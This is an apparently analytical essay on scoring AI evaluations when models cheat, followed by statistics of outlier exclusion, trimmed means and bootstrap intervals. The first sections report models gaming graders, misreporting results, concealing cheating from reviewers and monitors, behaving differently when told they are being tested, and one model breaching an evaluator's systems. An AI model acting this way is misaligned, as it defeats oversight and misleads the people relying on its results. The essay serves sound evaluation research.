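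There is some evidence that models cheat when they are stuck. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a cybersecurity task that the institute had accidentally made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. CAISI's *Background* to its work on cheating reports an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of well-known benchmarks, and some leading models cheated in most cases. However, an impossible task can't show how often a model cheats on tasks it could have solved.

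Based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, METR believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. That fits a time horizon of 11.3 hours much better than one of 270 hours, and suggests that Sol would not have solved most of the long tasks on which it cheated. But METR was judging the model as a whole, and didn't turn that judgement into a corrected time horizon.

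The more direct approach is to close the loophole and run the task again. The evaluators should replace all the runs on that task, including the honest ones. For example, if a model solves a task honestly half the time and cheats whenever it gets stuck, half its runs are honest passes and half are cheating. Discarding the cheating runs would give a score of 100%. Rerunning only those runs with the loophole closed would give 75%, because half of them would pass. Rerunning everything would give 50%, the correct score, as would counting the cheating as failure. Replacing only the cheating runs has the same fault as rerunning only failures, since it gives the model a second chance when its first attempt went badly.

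Evaluators also have to specify which hypothetical situation they mean, as ICH asks of drug researchers. A model may waste much of the run looking for a loophole if they close it without saying so, but it may work on the task properly from the start if they tell it not to cheat. To prevent cheating, CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline and has put clearer rules in its prompts for several benchmarks.

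The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick test, described there as very tentative, that added one line to a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the earlier Fable 5.1 took it in 57% and 53%. If every shortcut led to a pass, counting cheating as success rather than failure would raise Fable 5.2's score by 34 points without the line and 7 points with it. The prompt is therefore part of the target quantity for any score that depends on how often the model cheats.

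Worst-case bounds are harder to find for a time horizon than for an average. Changing a pass to a failure can only lower an average, but it can raise a time horizon. When METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve can cross 50% later. Counting a cheating run on a very short task as a failure could therefore raise the estimate. The figures of 11.3 and 270 hours for Sol each come from treating every cheating run the same way, so they may not be the lowest and highest estimates the data allow. To find those, METR would have to try different combinations of passes and failures for the cheating runs.

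### When to discard and when to count as failure

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* bases the treatment on how common the cheating is. When cheating is rare, evaluators may be able to use review tools to find the affected runs and discard them by hand. When it is common and affects many tasks, CAISI suggests having an AI judge check for broken rules as part of scoring and automatically marking runs that break them as failures.

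Discarding runs with cheating is reasonable when cheating is rare, because the score is then almost the same as if those runs were counted as failures. The gap between the two scores is the share of runs with cheating multiplied by the pass rate of the other runs. In the example, it is 0.10 × 0.556, or 5.6 points. With cheating in 0.3% of runs, it is less than a third of a point.

Discarding is also fairer to the model when the evaluators are partly to blame. When CAISI reviewed its old evaluations, it found that its instructions for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, didn't forbid looking up answers online. Its prompt for CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software vulnerabilities, was too strict. It banned looking up any additional information, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target software's source code, as a human researcher would. CAISI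 has since rewritten both sets of rules. A model that downloaded source code under the old CVE-Bench rule broke the instructions but did nothing that CAISI objected to. CAISI's definition of cheating depends on what the evaluators intended to measure, so a model can cheat without breaking a rule or knowing that it did anything wrong.

When cheating is common, the case for counting it as failure is much stronger. Discarding the runs with cheating would remove many runs, often from the hardest tasks, and a model could raise its score by cheating whenever it was about to fail. Counting cheating as failure removes that advantage and keeps the set of tasks the same for every model. It also matches the user's experience, since someone who asks for working software doesn't get it if the model only fools the tests.

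However, a rule that depends on how often a model cheats can make scores hard to compare. CAISI doesn't say where "rare" ends, so if one model cheats in 1% of its runs and another in 10%, evaluators could discard the first model's cheating runs and count the second's as failures. The two scores would then measure different things. Using one treatment for the whole benchmark would be better. Where the rules were clear, counting cheating as failure seems the better default, since it lowers an occasional cheater's score very little. Where the rules were unclear, the evaluators can fix them and rerun the task for every model.

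The main exception is an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, where underestimating a model may be worse than overestimating it. A model that cheated on a task it could have solved gets the same zero as one that could not have solved it. Evaluators who want to rule out a capability should report the upper bound next to the composite score. For an ordinary pass rate, this bound is often informative. If a model would reach only 20% even with every cheating run counted as a pass, it hardly matters how those runs are scored. Sol's upper figure was far outside the range that METR's tasks could measure, so it ruled out very little.

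Evaluators must also decide how to score a run in which the model tries to cheat, fails, and then solves the task properly. The run is a pass if they want to know what the model can do, but a failure if they want to know how often it does the job within the rules. If a report says only "we counted cheating as failure", readers can't tell how such runs were scored.

### Cheating that reviewers miss, and honest runs that they flag

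In the examples so far, the evaluators know which runs involved cheating. In practice, they have to identify those runs from transcripts that may be too long and too numerous for people to read.

In CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three AI models reviewed each transcript. Each reviewer received the run's score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating for that benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. The reviewers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection when the average was 5 or more. Another flag marked cases where the cheating had directly produced the solution, which helps distinguish them from runs where a model tried to cheat and then solved the task honestly.

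Hamin and Edelman used this system to get their reported rates of successful cheating. The highest was 4.8%, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. The rate on Cybench was 0.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, it was 0.1% for obtaining the solution and 0.2% for gaming the grader.

The UK institute found much higher rates in its study of July 2026, partly because it counted attempts as well as successes. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures for its cybersecurity tasks:

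| Model | Runs with detected cheating attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The rate for GPT-5.4 is 67 of 475 runs. If those runs are independent, the 95% interval is about 11% to 17%, so chance alone could explain why its rate is higher than those of the other two OpenAI models. These rates don't measure how much cheating would have raised a score, because many attempts fail. UK AISI also reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and to the best of its knowledge no undetected cheating has affected them.

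An AI monitor produced the study's figures. UK AISI adjusted the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on examples of cheating that people had identified. This test can't measure how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating that people also overlook, so the institute treats its rates as lower bounds.

Asking the models whether they cheated is unreliable, because they didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not reliable evidence either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because it decides when to write any, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of unauthorised actions in 40% of its cases.

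Missed cheating and false flags have different effects on the score, depending on the treatment. In the example with 50 honest passes, 40 honest failures and 10 passes by cheating, the results would be:

| Reviewers' mistakes | Flagged runs counted as failures | Flagged runs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 55.6% |
| Miss 2 of the 10 cheating runs | 52% | 56.5% |
| Flag 10% of honest passes and 10% of honest failures | 45% | 55.6% |
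| Flag 10% of honest passes only | 45% | 52.9% |

Missed cheating raises the score under both treatments. False flags lower it if the evaluators count flagged runs as failures, because some honest passes become zeros. If they discard flagged runs, false flags bias the score only if they affect passes and failures at different rates, which they often do. For instance, CAISI's early method of flagging unexpected solutions could produce false flags only on passes. CAISI deliberately had its reviewers flag too much at that stage, because people then checked the flags and used the mistakes to improve the instructions.

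When cheating is rare, false flags can easily distort a score more than the cheating does. Suppose a model passes 600 of 1,000 runs, three of them by cheating, so that the correct composite score is 59.7%. A reviewer catches all three but also flags 2% of the honest passes, or another 12 runs. Automatically counting the flagged runs as failures gives 58.5%. This removes an error of 0.3 points but introduces one of 1.2 points in the other direction. That is a good reason to have people confirm each flag when cheating is rare, as CAISI suggests, whatever they then do with the run.

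AI reviewers can flag many honest runs as cheating. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on a recent study, says that AI auditors caught about 98% of cheating in agents' logs but raised roughly 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that rate, three out of five flagged runs would be honest. CAISI's reviewers became significantly more reliable on cybersecurity challenges once they could see the intended solutions, and clearer task rules further reduced false positives.

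Human checks can also fail. When peralice's group ran its unfinished benchmark on Fable 5.2, the model seemed so honest that the few flags looked like bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, the flags were right, and the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. Fable 5.2 still cheated far less than other models, in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) likewise describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat. If reviewers are not simply missing more of the cheating, its decline would make all these choices matter less.

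Differences in detection can also distort comparisons between models. If a monitor catches 90% of one model's cheating and 50% of another's, detected rates of 14% and 8% mean that both models cheated in about 16% of runs. The second model's score would also include more of the passes it got by cheating.

Evaluators can include some of this uncertainty in the confidence interval. An ordinary bootstrap omits it because it resamples the labeled runs and treats every label as correct. Suppose the reviewers flag eight passes as cheating, with no false flags, and an earlier test showed that they catch 40 out of 50 known cases, or 80%. They have then probably missed about two more, so the composite score should be 50% instead of 52%. With only 50 test cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 67% to 89%, which puts the corrected score anywhere from 48% to 51% before any sampling error in the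 runs. To include both sources of error, the evaluators can resample the test cases as well as the runs in each bootstrap repetition and recalculate the correction each time. This works only if the cheating in the test cases resembles the cheating in the evaluation, and a new model may cheat in ways that no earlier model did.

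## Dropping runs because they differ from the others

A comparative rule drops a run because its score stands out from the rest. Evaluators who write the rule down in advance can't tailor it to the results, but the naive interval still fails because they use the same scores to set the cutoff and compute the average, and dropping the outlying runs hides how widely the scores vary.

Single pass-or-fail runs can't be outliers in any useful sense, because they have only two possible scores. A rule that drops anything more than two standard deviations from the mean would drop nothing when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%. At a pass rate of 90%, the standard deviation is 0.3 and every failure lies three standard deviations below the mean, so the rule would drop all the failures and leave a score of 100%.

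Comparative rules therefore make sense only for results that can take many values, such as costs, times, or scores from complete passes through a benchmark, like the 23 passes through LiveMCPBench. From here on, "run" means one complete pass unless otherwise stated.

Psychologists have long used rules to handle response times that differ from the rest. According to *The hazards of dealing with response time outliers*, the most common method is to cut off values beyond a threshold, often a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. That mean may be calculated for the whole sample, one experimental condition or one person. Some researchers discard the values beyond the threshold, while others replace them with the most extreme value allowed. Evaluators who time AI agents have the same options, and if they choose among them after seeing the results, they are using an after-the-fact rule.

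### Dropping the lowest of five

Suppose evaluators run a benchmark five times and always drop the lowest score. The scores are normally distributed with true average μ and standard deviation σ.

The lowest of five normally distributed scores is on average 1.163σ below the mean, μ. All five scores sum to 5μ on average, so the other four sum to 4μ + 1.163σ, and their average is μ + 0.29σ. If the standard deviation between passes is 4 points, dropping the lowest score raises the average by about 1.2 points.

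Dropping a score also makes the rest look more consistent than they are. The variance among the four kept scores averages 0.67σ², so the usual formula gives a variance of 0.67σ²/4, or 0.17σ², for their average. The true variance is 0.22σ², slightly more than the 0.20σ² for the average of all five. The naive interval is therefore too high and too narrow.

With only five scores, the interval is so wide that it often contains μ anyway. The harm is much greater when evaluators apply the rule to each of many tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 50 tasks, each attempt gets a mark out of 100, and marks on the same task vary with a standard deviation of 10. If the evaluators attempt each task five times and drop the lowest mark, the overall score rises by 2.9 points. The naive interval for average performance on those 50 tasks extends 1.1 points to each side, so it contains the true average less than 1%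 of the time.

MLPerf discards the lowest and highest results, which avoids the upward shift if the results are symmetrically distributed, but the remaining results still understate the variation between runs. With five normally distributed results, the usual formula applied to the middle three estimates the variance of their average as 0.12σ² on average, while the true variance is 0.23σ², so the correct standard error is about 1.4 times the naive one. MLCommons instead gives a general tolerance for its published times, very roughly plus or minus 2.5% for imaging benchmarks and 5% for the others.

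### A cutoff at two standard deviations

A rule that treats high and low scores alike can also make the interval unreliable when there are many runs. Suppose the evaluators have a large number n of normally distributed scores, with true mean 0 and true standard deviation 1, and drop every score more than two sample standard deviations from the sample mean.

The rule keeps 95.45% of the scores. Their variance is 0.774, because the most extreme scores have gone. The usual formula divides this by the number of kept scores:

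naive variance = 0.774 / (0.9545n) = 0.81/n

This would be correct if the evaluators had fixed the cutoffs at −2 and 2 beforehand, since that would be a per-run rule. But that would have required knowing the true average, which they are trying to estimate. They use the sample mean instead, so the cutoffs move with it.

Suppose the sample mean is too high by a small amount d. Both cutoffs move up by d. Near 2, the density of the normal distribution is 0.054, so the upper cutoff lets in an extra 0.054d of the scores, each about 2. The lower cutoff removes another 0.054d, each about −2. Together, these changes add 4 × 0.054d = 0.216d to the total per run. Dividing by the 95.45% of scores kept gives 0.226d, so moving the cutoffs raises the mean of the kept scores by that amount when the sample mean is already too high.

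If M is the average the evaluators would have got with fixed cutoffs, and x̄ is the mean of all the scores, the average they actually get is approximately M + 0.226x̄. The variance of M is 0.81/n, the variance of x̄ is 1/n, and the covariance between them is 0.774/n. So

true variance = (0.81 + 2 × 0.226 × 0.774 + 0.226²) / n = 1.21/n

In units of 1/√n, the naive 95% interval extends 1.96 × √0.81 = 1.76 to each side, and the true standard error is √1.21 = 1.10. The interval therefore extends only 1.60 true standard errors to each side. A normal variable falls within that distance of its centre 89% of the time, so the evaluators' intervals miss the true average in 11% of evaluations, more than twice the intended 5%.

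Keeping every score would have given a variance of 1/n. Dropping the outliers made the estimate less precise, even though the formula made it look more precise.

The same calculation works for other cutoffs:

| Cutoff, in standard deviations | Scores dropped | Naive variance | True variance | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 13.4% | 0.64/n | 1.33/n | 82% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.81/n | 1.21/n | 89% |
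| 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.92/n | 1.09/n | 93% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.98/n | 1.03/n | 94% |

When scores are normally distributed, a cutoff at three standard deviations does little harm because it rarely drops one. More data does not improve any of these coverage figures, because the naive and true variances shrink at the same rate.

Evaluators might also reapply the rule to the scores they kept until it removes nothing more. Each round shrinks the standard deviation, which brings the cutoffs closer together. With a large set of normally distributed scores and a cutoff of two standard deviations, repeating the rule removes about 15% of the scores, even though none were faulty.

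The general theory behind the calculation comes from *Another Approach to Asymptotics and Bootstrap of Randomly Trimmed Means* (Chen and Giné, 2004). The paper gives a formula for the variance of an average whose cutoffs come from the data. It also shows that such an average estimates the mean of the scores between the cutoffs an unlimited sample would produce. For a symmetric distribution this equals the ordinary mean, so the evaluators in the example above were estimating the right quantity, even though their interval was wrong.

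Real scores often have more irregular distributions. In *An Updated Guide to Robust Statistical Methods in Neuroscience*, Wilcox and Rousselet (2023) describe two common mistakes in dealing with outliers, one of which is to discard them and then use a standard method. They warn that the standard error can then be off by a factor of 2 and that a larger sample doesn't help. If the standard error were half the correct size, a nominal 95% interval would have about 67% coverage. They don't object to discarding a value that is demonstrably invalid, such as a measurement outside physiological limits.

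The other mistake they list is using the mean and standard deviation to look for outliers. Their example is the values 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 100 and 100. In what statisticians call masking, the two values of 100 raise the mean to 27 and the standard deviation to 45, so each is only 1.6 standard deviations from the mean and the rule keeps both.

In very small samples, an outlier can inflate the standard deviation so much that a rule based on standard deviations cannot exclude it. A score can be at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean of n scores, which is 1.79 for five scores. A two-standard-deviation rule can therefore never drop anything from five runs or fewer, even if four of them scored 60 and the fifth scored 0. A three-standard-deviation rule needs at least 11 runs before it can drop one.

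Wilcox and Rousselet prefer a rule based on medians. It drops a score if it is more than 2.24 × MAD/0.6745 from the median, where MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the median of the scores' distances from their median. For normal data, MAD/0.6745 estimates the standard deviation. One or two extreme scores barely change a median, so this rule is less likely to miss outliers. But it is still a comparative rule, and the usual standard error is wrong for the scores it keeps.

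### Repeating the exclusion in the bootstrap

*Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal* (Chen and Bien, 2019) describes how to recalculate the interval conditional on which points the rule removed. Simpler remedies skip that calculation and treat the exclusion as part of the estimate.

The most general of these methods uses the bootstrap. The evaluators put the dropped runs back before resampling. For each bootstrap sample, they recompute the cutoffs, apply the exclusion rule and average the remaining scores. If they instead dropped the outliers once at the start and resampled only the remaining runs, the bootstrap would have the same fault as the naive formula.

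Chen and Giné recommended this approach because their variance formula depends on how densely the scores are packed around the cutoffs, which evaluators don't know. They proved that the repeated-exclusion bootstrap gives the correct spread in large samples when the cutoffs are based on the median and the MAD, or on quartiles, as in a box plot. Their more general theorem also covers cutoffs based on the mean and standard deviation, as long as extreme scores are not too common.

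For example, ten runs of a benchmark might score 40, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62 and 63. The mean is 58.6 and the standard deviation is 6.7, so the 40 is 2.8 standard deviations below the mean and the two-standard-deviation rule excludes it. The remaining nine runs have a mean of 60.7 and a naive confidence interval, using the *t* distribution, of 59.5 to 61.9.

Repeating the exclusion in every bootstrap sample gives a very different interval, from about 54 to about 62. Some samples contain no score of 40, and some contain one, which the rule drops. But about 26% contain two or more. In a sample of ten, two equal scores can never both be more than 1.9 standard deviations from the mean, so the rule keeps them and the average falls to around 56 or lower. The interval therefore reflects a weakness in the rule, which is that if the model had collapsed in one more of the ten passes, the evaluators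 would have dropped nothing and reported a much lower score.

With the median-based rule, the evaluators would drop the same run and report the same 60.7. The rule would keep the 40s only in bootstrap samples that contain at least five of them, about one sample in 600, so the lower end of the interval would stay above 59. Two rules can exclude the same runs from the actual data and still require different intervals, because they would exclude different runs from other data.

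Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, already use a version of this method. A run there usually means training a program from scratch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) noted that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor, and found that 3 to 10 runs per task were usual. It proposed the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Its bootstrap resamples the runs within each task and recalculates the interquartile mean each time. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) does this 50,000 times with three runs in each of 56 environments.

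Three runs are very few for a bootstrap. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 200 times, drew 10,000 small sets of those runs, and checked how often the interval contained the result from all 200. With three runs per task, the intervals were too narrow. The researchers suggested that evaluators with so few runs might need to set the nominal confidence level above 95% to get 95% coverage.

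With three runs of a single benchmark, a 95% bootstrap interval for the mean is too narrow. The lowest score has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of filling all three places in a bootstrap sample. That is more than the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at the lower end, and the same is true of the highest score, so the interval runs exactly from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are symmetric around the true average, there is a 1 in 8 chance that all three are above it and a 1 in 8 chance that all three are below, so the interval contains the true average 75% of the time. With five runs and normally distributed scores, coverage is roughly 85%.

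Repeating an exclusion rule inside a bootstrap of so few runs can't correct the interval, because the sample contains too little information about the spread. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends the *t* interval over the bootstrap for fewer than about eight runs, if the data are roughly normal. With three to five runs, evaluators would do better to keep them all and use the *t* interval, since they have too few to tell an outlier from ordinary variation.

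The bootstrap also doesn't correct the bias in the average. If the evaluators always drop the lowest of five scores, repeating that step in every bootstrap sample accounts for the extra variation it causes, but the reported score still estimates μ + 0.29σ rather than μ.

### Trimmed means

Another repair is to drop a fixed share of the scores from each end, whether or not they look unusual, and average the rest. This average is called a trimmed mean, and the repair also requires a standard error designed for it. A 20% trimmed mean of ten scores drops the two lowest and the two highest. MLCommons also uses a 20% trimmed mean when it discards the best and worst of five timings and averages the other three.

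The usual standard error is also wrong when evaluators drop runs for differing from the others. Sladekova and Field (2025), in *Robust statistical methods and the credibility movement of psychological science*, stress that using a trimmed mean takes more than discarding 20% of the scores from each end and carrying on as normal. Evaluators have to sort the scores to decide which to keep, so the kept scores are no longer independent. Sladekova and Field point out that removing outliers by hand causes the same problem.

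Tukey and McLaughlin proposed a solution in 1963. Instead of leaving out the trimmed scores when they measure the spread, evaluators replace each one with the nearest score they kept. This is called Winsorising. The standard error is then

SE = s_w / ((1 − 2γ)√n)

where s_w is the standard deviation of the Winsorised scores, n is the original number of scores and γ is the share trimmed from each end. The interval uses the *t* distribution with n − 2g − 1 degrees of freedom, where g is the number of scores trimmed from each end. Jurečková et al. give the large-sample variance that this formula estimates.

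Trimming two scores from each end of the ten above leaves 59, 60, 60, 61, 61 and 62, with a mean of 60.5. Winsorising turns the 40 and the 58 into 59 and the 63 into 62. The other score trimmed from the top is already 62. The winsorised scores are therefore 59, 59, 59, 60, 60, 61, 61, 62, 62 and 62, with a standard deviation of 1.27. Dividing this by 0.6 × √10 gives a standard error of 0.67. With five degrees of freedom, the *t* multiplier is 2.57, so the interval extends 1.7 points to each side.

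| Treatment of the ten scores | Average | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ten | 58.6 | 53.8 to 63.4 |
| Drop the 40 and ignore the exclusion | 60.7 | 59.5 to 61.9 |
| Drop outliers at two standard deviations, repeating this in the bootstrap | 60.7 | about 54 to 62 |
| 20% trimmed mean with the Tukey-McLaughlin standard error | 60.5 | 58.8 to 62.2 |

The trimmed interval is 3.4 points wide, compared with 2.4 for the naive interval from nine scores and 9.6 for the interval from all ten. Applying the usual formula to the six middle scores would have given 59.4 to 61.6, which is even narrower than the naive interval.

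Dropping four good scores to get rid of a bad one is less wasteful than it may seem, because the middle scores carry most of the information about the centre of a distribution, and the trimmed scores still help to determine where the middle is. For large samples of normal scores, the variance of a 20% trimmed mean is 1.14/n, compared with 1.21/n for the two-standard-deviation rule, which drops less than 5% of the scores. Keeping every score is best in that case, but only a little better, with a variance of 1/n.

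When extreme scores are common, trimming does much better than keeping every score. Wilcox and Rousselet describe a distribution Tukey devised, in which 90% of observations come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and 10% from one with a standard deviation of 10. Its graph looks almost the same as a standard normal curve, but its variance is 10.9 instead of 1. In a simulation with 40 observations, a test based on the 20% trimmed mean detected a real effect 71% of the time, compared with 62% for the median and 27% for the ordinary mean.

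The Tukey-McLaughlin interval is slightly too narrow in small samples. In Wilcox and Rousselet's simulations with normal data, tests at the 5% level wrongly rejected the true value 6.5% of the time with ten observations and 5.6% with 20, equivalent to coverage of 93.5% and 94.4%. That is close enough for most purposes. With five runs, only two degrees of freedom remain and the *t* multiplier is 4.3, so the interval is usually too wide to be very useful.

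Trimming 20% from each end also fails if the model collapses in three passes out of ten, because one of the three low scores stays in the average. *The Metrically Trimmed Mean as a Robust Estimator of Location* (Kim, 1992) proposes dropping a fixed share of the scores furthest from the median, on either side. This works well for a symmetric distribution with contamination on one side, as when some benchmark passes score far below the usual range but none can score far above it. Dropping the furthest 30% would remove all three collapses. However, the Tukey-McLaughlin formula assumes equal trimming at both ends, so this method needs its own standard error or a bootstrap that repeats the exclusion.

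### A rare collapse may be real

All of these methods give little or no weight to the pass that scored 40, and critics object that the 40 may be the most important result of the ten. If nothing was wrong with the equipment, the model itself performed that badly, and its users will sometimes get the same result.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports rare catastrophic failures of DQN, a well-known reinforcement learning algorithm, in nearly every environment tested. In a simple game called Cliff World, some trained agents got permanently stuck in a corner, and a few learned to jump off the cliff every time. Removing those agents because DQN shouldn't behave like that on a simple task would hide the algorithm's shortcomings.

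The same guide shows that a limit on the length of each attempt can hide collapses even when no one drops a run. It compared limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps in a game called Mountain Car. The shorter limits capped how badly an attempt could score, which made the average look better and the variance much smaller.

A collapsed run can also help people find a fault they can fix. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) trained an agent 40 times on each of several simulated movement tasks. On a walking task, several runs had learned nothing after 500 episodes, and most of those were no better after another 500. The other runs varied fairly little. Because the failed runs diverged so early, the researchers suspected a problem in the first stage of training and looked for causes. They would have had no reason to do so if they had dropped those runs.

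Looking into an outlier may turn up a fault unrelated to the model, such as a server running out of disk space. The evaluators can then exclude every run with that fault, as long as they also check the ordinary-looking runs for it.

If they find no fault, they have to decide what the score is meant to estimate. The trimmed mean estimates how well the model does in a typical pass, so it is reasonable for the collapse to get little weight. Measuring how well the model does on average requires the ordinary mean, which counts the collapse in full. Either mean is a valid score, but it is misleading to report the trimmed mean as "average performance".

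The choice between a trimmed mean and an average can change which agent ranks higher. Suppose one agent scores 60 in every pass, while another scores 62 in nine passes out of ten and 20 in the tenth. The second agent has the higher trimmed mean, 62 against 60, but the lower average, 57.8 against 60.

For costs, the gap can be larger still, because a few runs are often far more expensive than the rest. Suppose the median run costs $10 and the logarithm of the cost is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The mean cost is then $16.49, but the 20% trimmed mean is $11.11. In Wilcox and Rousselet's simulations with a distribution of this shape and 30 observations, the usual interval for the mean had about 88% coverage, and the interval for the trimmed mean had about 93%. The second interval is more reliable, but someone budgeting for 1,000 runs needs the mean to estimate the total cost.

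Keeping every run doesn't guarantee a good interval for the average either. Suppose the model collapses to 40 in a tenth of all passes and otherwise scores as it did in the other nine, so that its true average is 58.6. About 35% of sets of ten passes would contain no collapse, and nearly all of their intervals would be too high and too narrow to include 58.6. Even for the set that did contain one, the upper end of the interval from 53.8 to 63.4 is higher than any of the ten scores, because the formula assumes that chance could have raised the average as easily as lowered it.

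Evaluators can give readers more information by reporting typical performance and collapses separately. In this example, they could report a trimmed mean of 60.5, with an interval of 58.8 to 62.2, and add that one of the ten passes collapsed to 40. Ten passes are enough to measure typical performance to within two points, but not to estimate precisely how often the model collapses, because the Wilson interval for one out of ten is 2% to 40%.

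## Corrections from selective inference and what they require

Selective inference compares the result only with datasets that would have led to the same exclusions the rule actually made. This set of datasets is called the selection event. The bootstrap and the trimmed mean instead allow for all the exclusions the rule might have made.

### A score reported only when it is positive

Suppose evaluators estimate how many points a new model gains over an old one, with a standard error of 1, and publish the estimate only if it is positive. They observe a gain of 1.0. The naive 95% interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96.

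Published estimates are a biased sample. If the new model is really one point worse, 16% of evaluations will still produce a positive estimate, and only 84% of the naive intervals around those estimates will contain −1. If it is two points worse, none will contain −2, because any estimate low enough for its interval to include −2 is negative and so goes unpublished.

The corrected interval replaces the normal distribution with a truncated normal, which is the same bell curve cut off at zero and scaled up so that the remaining probabilities add to 1. If the true gain is θ, the chance that a published estimate is at least x is

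P(X ≥ x | X > 0) = Φ(θ − x) / Φ(θ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The interval contains every θ for which this chance lies between 2.5% and 97.5%. With x = 1 and θ = −2.93, it is Φ(−3.93)/Φ(−2.93) = 0.0000425/0.0017, or 2.5%. With θ = 2.93, it is 97.5%. The corrected interval is therefore −2.93 to 2.93.

| Observed gain | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
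|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.86 to 2.06 | −36.8 to 1.15 |
| 1.0 | −0.96 to 2.96 | −2.93 to 2.93 |
| 2.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 | −0.37 to 3.96 |
| 4.0 | 2.04 to 5.96 | 2.03 to 5.96 |

For an estimate of 4.0, the two intervals nearly agree, because a model with a true gain near 4 would almost always have produced a positive estimate. At 2.0, only the naive interval excludes zero. Just above the cutoff, the corrected interval is extremely wide. Even if the true gain were −30, the very rare positive estimates would mostly lie between 0 and 0.1, so an estimate of 0.1 is still compatible with a gain of −30.

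This interval has conditional coverage, meaning that 95% of the published intervals contain the true gain, whatever that gain is.

### The same calculation for dropped runs

Chen and Bien extend this reasoning to outliers in regression. An average score is the simplest regression, one with no predictors, and for that case their mean-shift model is

y_i = μ + u_i + ε_i

where y_i is the score of run i, μ is the true average, and the ε_i are independent normal errors with the same standard deviation σ. For an ordinary run, u_i is zero. For an outlier, it is some other fixed number. An outlier in this model is a run whose expected score has shifted, perhaps because of a fault, and not an ordinary run with bad luck.

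Let M be the set of m runs that the rule keeps. The target is the average expected score of the runs in M, which equals μ if the rule has excluded every outlier. If the evaluators had fixed M beforehand, the average of the kept scores would be normally distributed around this target with a standard error of σ/√m.

The next step is to work out which datasets would have led to the same M. Chen and Bien do this for exclusion rules that can be written as quadratic inequalities in the scores. The two-standard-deviation rule is one, since it drops a run when (y_i − ȳ)² > 4s². Another drops runs with a large Cook's distance, which measures how much a fitted regression changes when one observation is left out. For a plain average, a cutoff of 4/n drops scores more than 2(n − 1)/n standard deviations from the mean, or 1.8 for ten runs. Rules based on DFFITS, a similar measure, also qualify, as does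 Huber regression, which gives large errors less weight than ordinary regression does and treats the points with the largest errors as outliers.

With ten runs, the selection event is a region in ten dimensions. Chen and Bien reduce it to one dimension by holding fixed the dropped scores and the differences among the kept scores, so that only the average of the kept scores varies. Solving the quadratic inequalities gives the values of that average that would have led to the same exclusions. The average then follows a normal distribution truncated to those values, and the interval is calculated as before.

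Take the ten passes from the earlier example, in which the rule dropped a score of 40 and kept nine scores with an average of 60.7. Let g be the gap between that average and the dropped score. The squared deviations of all ten scores add up to 20 + 0.9g², and the dropped score lies 0.9g from the overall mean. The rule therefore drops it when

0.81g² > 4(20 + 0.9g²)/9

which means a gap of more than 4.66 points in either direction. The table assumes that σ is known to be 2 and shows what happens if the dropped score had been higher than 40.

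| Dropped score | Kept averages that lead to the same exclusion | Naive interval | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below 35.3 or above 44.7 | 59.4 to 62.0 | 59.4 to 62.0 |
| 55 | Below 50.3 or above 59.7 | 59.4 to 62.0 | 58.8 to 62.0 |
| 55.9 | Below 51.2 or above 60.6 | 59.4 to 62.0 | 55.8 to 61.6 |

The correction matters only when the excluded run barely met the criterion for exclusion. It then shifts the interval towards the excluded score, because that score may have reflected ordinary variation.

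The correction makes no difference for the score of 40, whereas repeating the exclusion in the bootstrap gave an interval from about 54 to about 62. The results differ because the two methods make different assumptions about the 40. The bootstrap assumes the model scores this low in about one pass out of ten, so another set of ten passes might contain two such scores. The mean-shift model assumes a fault in that particular pass that has no bearing on the others. If the evaluators can't find a fault, the bootstrap's assumption seems safer, and the corrected interval would give them false confidence.

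### How the correction performs

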